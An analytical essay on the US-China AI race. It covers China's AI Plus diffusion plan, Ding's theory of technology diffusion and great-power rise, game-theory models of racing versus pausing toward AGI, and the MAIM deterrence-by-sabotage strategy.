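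The lead also belongs to American companies rather than the US government, and those companies overtake one another every few months. A single company that stopped for half a year would probably lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. The country can therefore use its lead to slow down only if something, most likely regulation, makes all its leading companies do so together. Buchanan's strategy depends on the kind of rule that many advocates of the race oppose.

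Neither the January 2025 order nor the September 2026 order requires the government to slow down at any point. Clayton uses the first half of Buchanan's argument. He said of the dangers of AI that "being first will better enable us to address those risks", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. That may be true, but it leaves open how much of its lead the US would give up and what would make it do so.

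The June 2026 scheme comes closer, because a company that waits for officials to examine its model loses some time. But the delay is at most about a month, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. The company also loses less than a month of progress, because it can use the model internally and keep training the next one during the examination.

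In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the US offered to give up its lead in atomic weapons for the sake of safety, but it would have disposed of its bombs only after other countries had accepted international control. It therefore gave up nothing when they refused. A government that followed Buchanan's advice might have to slow down first, while its rival was still catching up.

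## China's AI Plus plan and the aim of wide use

A month after the White House published its Action Plan, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" plan. It sets targets for how widely people should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for having the best model or reaching AGI. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution: "China is running a different kind of race". If he is right, the case for racing wrongly assumes that the two countries have the same goal.

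### What the State Council wants

The plan takes its name from "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to bring the internet into older industries. AI Plus covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and intelligent devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it expects China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

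According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian version of a Foreign Policy article, it is unclear what these percentages measure. They could refer to people, companies or devices. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts even when its owner never uses it, China could reach 70 percent through ordinary phone sales. Getting 70 percent of factories to hand real work to AI agents would be far harder.

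Chinese leaders hope that wide use will raise industrial productivity, help the country cope with an ageing population and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. They also want to use the data from China's factories, logistics networks and cities, often with small specialised models that are far from the frontier. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that China has much of an advantage in data, because Chinese companies have little incentive to share it and raw data doesn't easily turn into the specialised material that developers now need to train the best models. But a steel mill can still use its own data to run its furnaces better, even if that data would never improve a chatbot.

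Local governments carry out much of the plan, and they don't always spend money wisely. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Use has grown quickly since then, though from a low base. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a November 2025 estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China, or about 150 million, used AI. By December 2026 the most popular Chinese chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao, had about 380 million users a month, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Neither figure shows how close China is to the 70 percent target, because asking a chatbot for a recipe is different from using an agent to run a business.

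The government has also begun to worry about jobs. *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security, quotes the center's researcher Ruby Scanlon on how hard officials had pushed for wide use. The quotation appears in an article about their wish to promote AI without sacrificing employment. If unemployment rose, they might slow the uses of AI that save the most labour.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

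Official statements mostly suggest that China isn't racing to build the most capable AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and the AI Plus plan turned that into instructions for officials across the country. Such plans are good evidence of what leaders want most of the state to do, but much weaker evidence about a secret project, which no government would announce.

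In 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", which includes ordinary chatbots. Depending on the translation, the same sentence can sound like a race to AGI or like routine industrial policy.

The government's chip policy is more revealing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin draws on 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He reports that when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying it, and that none appeared to have been sold by the time he wrote. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would probably want every chip it could get, but one preparing for a longer race might turn the chips away to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers. Beijing's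 policy is therefore good evidence that it isn't sprinting to AGI, but only weak evidence that it has no longer-term ambition to build it.

China also has far less computing power than the US, though estimates of the gap vary. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's, and 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen times. An essay in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies have about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, also a sevenfold gap. Four American companies alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings.

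A shortage of chips limits what China can do, whatever its leaders want. Large data centres are hard to hide, so evidence about chips and data centres is more reliable than a speech. But it can't show what China would do with more chips. Its leaders may emphasise wide use partly because they can't yet lead in building the most capable AI, and they might change their minds if Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips.

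Some Chinese companies openly want to go further than AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud computing conference that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a beginning. He described three stages on the way to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts in the world to assist people, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's goal.

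These statements show what the companies are trying to do, or at least what they want investors and recruits to believe. Wu was speaking at an event meant to sell cloud computing, and a customer who expects superintelligence will want to rent more of it. American executives have similar reasons to make similar promises.

A company's roadmap doesn't show what the government intends. Graylin describes Chinese developers as fierce competitors rather than parts of a single national project, and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He adds that the Chinese government can still redirect companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips. If Beijing later decided to race, it could start with the researchers and models these companies already have.

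A government order to pool the country's best chips in one project would be stronger evidence of a national race, especially if the leading companies also stopped publishing their methods and models. Chinese companies have instead mostly competed for scarce chips and given away many of their best models.

On balance, China's government doesn't appear to be racing to build AGI, although several Chinese companies are trying to do so with limited resources. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that Beijing's decision whether to race will depend partly on how it judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion in the US could therefore lead China to start racing, which American officials believe it is already doing.

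According to The Freedom Frequency, some Chinese researchers think that combining AI with robots is a better route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than concentrating on models. If they are right, filling factories with intelligent machines would serve both the aim of wide use and the pursuit of AGI.

### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

The best-known argument for putting use first comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he asks why some countries gained more economic power than others from past industrial revolutions. An older theory holds that a country rises by inventing and then dominating the most important new industries, and that monopoly profits from those industries pay for further growth and, eventually, a stronger military.

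Ding thinks the larger gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. A business rarely benefits much from simply buying one. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the whole factory around smaller motors. Such changes take decades and require many engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses.

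Ding argues that a country's success depends on how many competent engineers it trains, how closely its universities work with businesses and how well its industries agree on standards. The country with the most brilliant inventors may not be the best at any of these. Small gains in hundreds of industries can add up to faster growth than a monopoly in one or two, and faster growth can pay for military power.

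Ding's example from the late nineteenth century is the United States, which became the world's leading economic power even though Germany led the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Under the older theory, Germany should have become the leading power. Ding credits the American system of using machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Gunmakers developed the method early in the century, and mechanics then applied it to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, because all these products needed accurately cut metal.

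The US hadn't invented most of the underlying technology. British engineers had pioneered machine tools, and Germany's technical universities were better at advanced engineering. But the US trained large numbers of practical mechanical engineers, many of them at colleges funded by federal land grants after 1862. Engineering societies then helped standardise parts such as screws, which made it easier to use one factory's methods in another.

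The US also had a huge domestic market, rich natural resources and millions of immigrants, so its engineers don't explain all of its rise. Ding's book covers only three industrial revolutions, a small number to derive a rule from. Even so, the US example shows that a country can rise to the top without leading in the most advanced science.

Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern. In a South China Morning Post interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he says a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades will decide the contest. Suppose one country's AI saves 20 percent of the labour on each task it is used for, and its businesses use it for 30 percent of the tasks where it would help. They save 6 percent of the labour across all those tasks. If a second country's AI saves only 15 percent but its businesses use it for half of those tasks, they save 7.5 percent.

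AI could break the pattern by doing much of the work of adoption itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an advanced AI agent might study a company's records, write the software that connects its systems and teach the staff to use it. If so, a shortage of engineers would matter much less, and the country with the best agents might also adopt AI fastest.

Faster adoption would make a short lead more valuable. A seven-month lead is about 2 percent of the time if an economy takes thirty years to absorb AI, but about a fifth if agents cut that to three years. A sudden jump in capability would also change the earlier example. A model that saved 60 percent of the labour on 30 percent of the tasks would save 18 percent overall, far more than the second country's 7.5 percent.

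AI would probably speed up adoption without removing all the obstacles. An agent can't learn much from records that exist only on paper, and a hospital still has to decide who is responsible when an agent's advice harms a patient. Factories need new machines, which somebody has to build and install. The objection is most convincing for software companies and other businesses that already work mostly on computers. Agents able to do this work would also weaken the case for ignoring the frontier, since, as Asia Times points out, somebody still has to invent what everyone else adopts.

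### Who leads in adoption

Many people assume that the US leads in inventing AI but China leads in applying it. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister and a China specialist, said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. A Foreign Affairs article published the following month, which Minval carried in Russian, argues that the US is ahead in adoption too.

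The article's main evidence is that American businesses already have the digital systems that make AI useful. They use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese businesses, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. A 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries ranked the US 17th and China in the bottom half. Small companies tend to adopt AI through software they already pay for, so AI will be harder to spread in a country where few companies use such software.

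After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, many Chinese hospitals, for example, announced that they were using its models, but some smaller ones lacked the computer systems to collect the necessary data. Rural hospitals often kept patient records on paper. In the US, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals can add AI to a system their staff already use. Many Chinese institutions instead bought separate machines with DeepSeek's model installed. Within months, analysts concluded that adoption had been slow and shallow.

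The article also finds American strengths of the kind that Ding considers decisive. Although China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, compared with 34,000 in the US, only 38 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2023–24, compared with 150 American ones. American universities and companies also published more than twice as many joint AI papers as Chinese ones did between 2015 and 2019. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so his theory doesn't imply that China is winning.

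Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The cloud index and the figures on joint papers predate ChatGPT. Cloud computing and business software make it easier to adopt AI, but they don't show how many companies have adopted it. The value of the software market also depends on prices, so if American companies pay more for the same software, a tenfold difference in sales overstates the difference in use.

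Estimates of how AI use in China compares with the US differ. Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in November 2025, compared with 15.4 percent in China. CSIS calculates that China still had about 2.6 times as many users because its population is so much larger. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost no difference, with 56 percent of respondents using AI in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. If Microsoft's much lower figures are roughly right, McKinsey's respondents can't have been typical of either population.

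China's lead may be clearer in factories. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. But many industrial robots repeat the same movements and need no modern AI, so this figure is better evidence of China's capacity to automate than of its present use of AI.

Experts disagree even about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in China in early 2026. CFR's *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* considers China ahead in deploying agents and quotes OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, as saying that at many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". The Foreign Affairs article says that the enthusiasm soon faded because of security flaws and poor performance. Both accounts could be true, since employees can rush to try a tool and later stop using it.

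The article also criticises AI Plus as too centralised. Local officials who follow it literally might move money from health care, where AI has proved useful, to a vague goal such as global cooperation. State support can also keep products on the market that few businesses want. These are real dangers, but central planning doesn't always slow adoption. With heavy government support, electric and plug-in hybrid cars have grown to more than half of new car sales in China. But while a car is a finished product, a business usually has to reorganise its work to benefit from AI.

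Most plausibly, the US leads in offices and software, and China may lead in some kinds of manufacturing. Qian warns against treating a Chinese plan as an achievement. The 90 percent target for 2030, for example, could impress foreign observers while China is still far from meeting it.

### Turning AGI into power

Adoption would still matter if AGI arrived suddenly, because a government can't use a capability that its armed forces and businesses haven't adopted. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes offers a framework for how the US or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. The losses matter because advocates of racing often treat AGI as a pure gain for whoever gets it first. Graylin cites World Bank figures showing that AI could affect over 60 percent of American workers, compared with about 40 percent in China. A sudden advance could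 therefore bring the US both larger economic gains and more disruption.

Armed forces can adopt AI so slowly that a lead disappears before they use it. Graylin says that approving a model for classified US military work can take more than a year. He mentions reports that the US planned its 2026 operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If the reports are right, American planners were using a model further behind the frontier than the best Chinese models. An army that takes 20 months to adopt a model gains little directly from a seven-month lead, though it shouldn't skip testing to get the newest one.

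Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for the whole government. It calls a lead at the frontier "essential but insufficient" because AI-driven discoveries will soon spread to America's rivals. It recommends that officials learn to spot useful breakthroughs and turn them into defences and weapons in the short time before rivals can do the same.

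A leader in AI might keep its lead longer by selling better AI, spending the revenue on chips and using them to build even better AI. RAND has studied when this kind of economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. Wide use doesn't start this cycle if most users pay nothing. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give away many of their best models.

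### A separate goal or another way to win

Within China, wide use of AI is largely a separate goal from supremacy. An ageing country needs higher productivity whether or not it has a rival, and a Chinese factory that uses AI well doesn't stop an American factory from doing the same. But Ding's theory connects wide use to power, because a country whose economy grows faster for decades can eventually afford a stronger military. That power grows slowly, though, so other countries have time to respond.

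The Chinese scholar Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, urges China to spread cheap open-source AI abroad to gain commercial and geopolitical influence. This resembles the American hope of getting most of the world to use American chips and models. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that Washington is neglecting this second race while it concentrates on the frontier. She writes that African developers choose models for practical reasons, such as whether they can afford them and how much control they get.

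China gains limited influence from open-weight models because users control the copies they download. Once a company in Nairobi has downloaded one, Beijing can't switch it off or threaten to do so, whereas an American company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet. China could gain more leverage through the censorship built into its models, or by also supplying the chips and data centres, which Graylin says is the long-term plan. Even then, it would have influence over its customers rather than dominance over the United States.

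A government that mainly wants wide use also has less reason to rush the next frontier model. Businesses will need years to absorb the models that already exist, so a delay of a few months does them little harm. A government can't accept that delay as easily if it expects the next model to let a rival disarm it, or to let it disarm others. China's leaders can therefore put use first only while they believe that nobody is about to gain a decisive advantage at the frontier.

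## Game-theory models of racing and pausing

Whether China and the US race depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Game theory can show which outcomes of such choices are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Whoever builds the model has to supply estimates of how large the risks and rewards of advanced AI are, because game theory can't determine them.

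### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

A common argument for racing is that if we don't build AGI, they will, and that would be worse. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the argument, points out that it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game both sides would rather hold back together than race together, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, in which country A's comes first:

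| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs to reflect their own view. They lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because a race makes war and loss of control more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not be decisive. Finally, they raise the payoff for holding back together from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could reduce the risks further. The result is a trust dilemma:

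| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 5 by holding back with B and only 3 by racing alone, so it prefers to hold back if it expects B to do the same. If it expects B to race, it still prefers to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries have to convince each other that they will choose restraint. Katzke and Futerman also think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

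The two games differ in whether racing alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint. Lowering the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 doesn't affect this, so the first table would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the payoff for racing alone to 3 only makes it equal to the payoff for mutual restraint, and a country unsure of its rival would still race. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 would have been enough by itself to change the game. That change also needs the most defense, because it counts benefits from cooperation that the two countries haven't yet arranged.

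Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the tables summarize their argument but don't prove it. They also leave open whether human extinction would be worse for a country than domination by its rival. If it were, and racing together made extinction likely enough, the payoff for a mutual race could fall below 0. A country that was certain its rival would race should then hold back, as in the game of chicken.

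*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when a country would gain by racing alone. In its model, two countries develop AGI either at a normal pace or at a faster pace with less effort to reduce risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. The countries are equally likely to come first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x, of coming first.

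Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a slower country wins 30 percent of the time. The gain is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, so if c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If coming second were worth 60, the gain would be 8, and the same c would produce a trust dilemma.

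Once a rival accelerates, a country suffers the loss c whatever it does, so c gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion by similar reasoning. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so a worse catastrophe deters nobody. Even players who count the damage to themselves deploy too early, because each ignores the equal damage to the other.

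This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because the countries in their model can avoid the harm if both hold back. The danger of a catastrophe can therefore restrain a country only if it thinks its own restraint might help prevent one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

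Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round, so countries care about what AI earns them in the meantime. In the example where accelerating alone gains 16 and costs 10, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, holding back is stable when the normal pace earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the normal pace has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away.

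### Racing to the precipice

A developer can take a middle course between racing and holding back by cutting its safety work a little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

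A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Going from full precautions to none adds only one point to a team's score, so when µ, the maximum possible capability, is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

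A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With µ set at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
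|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity generally increase the danger. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. With n teams, the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. A team with four rivals has less reason to worry about this added risk than a team with one, because it probably wouldn't have won without the cut.

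Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut safety, since it will probably lose if it is careful. When all capabilities are public, even the strongest team cuts safety if a rival is close behind. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, its rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.6, and it would prefer an almost 60 percent chance of safe success to certain defeat.

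The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, because its rival would then have to abandon all precautions to catch up. At that level the leader wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety level at 0.6, because losing would matter less to its rival.

Extra teams can, however, make the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low, though neither is ever safer in the model than complete ignorance.

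Public tests show today's AI companies roughly where their competitors stand, and the top models are often only weeks apart. In this model, that combination is dangerous. But the model's teams each make a single decision and can't respond to one another. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy with a model in which two firms can adjust their speed over time. In the model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or choose pacing, which limits how fast the frontier advances without necessarily stopping it.

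When the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not; when the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are stable, as in a trust dilemma. If racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm, the model implies that both firms do better by pacing together once the risk of disaster exceeds about 10 percent a year. But each might still race if it expected the other to.

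In this model, hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The two results are compatible. Rivals that can't restrain one another are more likely to cut corners when they learn that the race is close, while rivals already restraining one another need to see what the others are doing. Public information about AI capabilities is therefore more useful when companies or countries can respond to it by slowing down.

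### When pausing becomes the selfish choice

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop this assumption and ask when a country would pause purely out of self-interest. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

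Two countries each choose to race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control of its system. The model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the follower.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to the value of winning safely. It can be greater than 1.
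- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably greater capability leads to victory.
- The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so harmful that both countries pause. In Preemption, each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe, so both race. In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other does, but both may race because neither trusts the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the follower races because cutting corners gives it a better chance of overtaking.

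Suppose the two countries are equally capable and σ is 0.1, one of the values the paper uses. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5, which raises its chance to 81.8 percent.

With a winner's advantage of 1, losing is worth nothing, so each country can expect 0.5 if both pause. A country that races alone can expect 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because 15 percent of its victories end in catastrophe. Pausing is better once C exceeds 1.59. If the rival is racing, C has to be much higher, because a country that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning. The paper's appendix gives formulas for both cases. At parity they become:

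- If the rival pauses, pause when C > (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1.
- If the rival races, pause when C > (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × 0.5 − 1.

| | Winner's advantage of 1 | Winner's advantage of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the rival pauses | C above 1.59 | C above 0.81 |
| Pause even if the rival races | C above 8.86 | C above 5.91 |

If the winner takes everything, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when, for example, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), and a trust dilemma when it is three times as bad (C = 3). A country would pause whatever its rival did only if a catastrophe were nearly nine times as bad. With a winner's advantage of 0.7, the thresholds for a trust dilemma and for pausing regardless are both lower, because the loser also gets something.

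A lead produces the asymmetric case. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and the winner still takes everything. If both paused, the leader would win 88 percent of the time. The follower could raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader paused. For any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races in equilibrium. Aschenbrenner hopes that a large lead would allow the US to stop and work on safety. In this model the leader does stop, but its pause gives the follower an incentive to take risks that endanger both.

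Greater uncertainty (σ) makes pausing more attractive because cutting corners then has less effect on the outcome. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals falls from 1.59 to 0.76. This variable represents the role of luck in the race. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but that doesn't match their formulas, in which one country always wins.

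### How much depends on the assumptions

In this model, one country wins even when both pause, so a pause amounts to a slower and perfectly safe race. Under a real moratorium nobody would build superintelligence, and a country that broke the agreement might be certain to build it first. If a mutual halt were still worth 0.5 to each country, C would have to exceed 2.33 rather than 1.59 to keep them from breaking it. The model is therefore better evidence for careful development than for a lasting ban.

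The 15 percent risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the model requires an estimate of how much danger a country adds by racing instead of pausing, and no survey figure they cite measures that. If racing gave the same boost with a risk of only 5 percent, the threshold at parity would rise from 1.59 to about 6.8. A government that trusts its engineers to keep the risk low might therefore race even if it agreed with others about how bad a catastrophe would be.

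A country that would not race outright may still gain by cutting safety slightly. If C is 2 and the winner takes everything, neither of two equal countries wants to accept a 15 percent risk while the other pauses. But under the same formula, a country that accepted a 5 percent risk for a smaller boost could expect about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for a full pause. C would have to be at least 4 to remove the temptation to cheat even slightly. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third option, between racing and pausing, might be rational in some circumstances.

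Limiting the model to two countries probably makes restraint look easier than it is. A third country could race while the other two paused, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. The US and China have most of the necessary chips, so a two-player model may be a fair simplification for now. It fits companies less well, since several American developers compete closely with one another as well as with Chinese developers.

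The people and companies within a country also have different interests. A president facing an election may care more about announcing a breakthrough this year than about a catastrophe a decade away. An AI company may gain from a race that harms its country. But officials who fear losing control of AI could restrain a government that would otherwise race. Calculating a country's best choice therefore doesn't predict what its leaders will do.

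Finally, the model leaves out verification, which matters most in the trust dilemma. With equal countries and a winner-takes-all prize, if C is 2, a country should pause only if it is at least 79 percent confident that its rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 48 percent when C is 3 and 20 percent when C is 5. This supports Katzke and Futerman's point that imperfect verification can be enough if a race would be sufficiently dangerous. But when the danger is only moderately greater than the prize, a little suspicion is enough to start a race.

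### Belief in a winner-takes-all prize

Suppose the governments of two equally capable countries both put C at 1.2, between the thresholds of 0.81 and 1.59. With the same technology and the same dangers, they will race if they believe the winner takes everything, but can settle on a mutual pause if they believe the loser keeps 30 percent of the value.

The other models give similar results. Greater enmity makes teams skimp more on safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a larger gap between first and second prize makes racing alone more attractive in Abraham and colleagues'. These results don't rule out that superintelligence would give its first owner complete dominance, and if it would, a government that understood this would have more reason to race. But countries act on what they believe, so an exaggerated account of the prize can start a race that a more accurate one would have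 prevented.

Katzke and Futerman would object that belief in a decisive prize also makes racing more dangerous, because a rival might go to war to avoid losing. Roussel and colleagues' model can't represent this, since it leaves out war and treats the size of the prize and the harm from a catastrophe as independent. Fear of war could offset some of the temptation to race, but only if the leader took the threat seriously. In the meantime, both countries would be more suspicious of each other.

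Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because they think governments increasingly fear loss of control. They cite warnings from leading scientists, the AI safety institutes that several countries founded, and Biden's 2023 executive order. But Trump has since replaced that order with a policy of dominance, which suggests that belief in the prize has been growing too. Nothing in the model suggests that fear will grow faster than that belief.

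A leader could reduce the winner's advantage by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence with the loser. If the US waited to make this promise until it was clearly winning, as Aschenbrenner proposed, China would already have decided whether to race. An earlier promise could influence that decision if China believed it.

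## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage

The formal models mostly leave out the possibility that a country losing the race could use force to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to do this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts Aschenbrenner's premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. But it concludes that no state should seek that control. Rivals could not trust a state's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished.

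Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are describing incentives states already have, not advocating attacks. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, explains how the threat is supposed to lead to restraint. China expects American domination to be disastrous for the Communist Party, so it threatens to attack American AI projects. The US would rather give up some AI progress than fight China, so the two agree to go slower.

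### Three parts and a ladder

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Competitiveness includes making more chips at home and using AI widely in the economy and the armed forces. A country can do all of this without seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

States would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The earlier steps serve as warnings and give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tie the threat to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

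Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, had already proposed enforcing limits on AI by force. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in David Abecassis, *Refining MAIM*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Basic forms of MAIM are easier to start because they need no treaty, but they leave each government to decide for itself when to attack.

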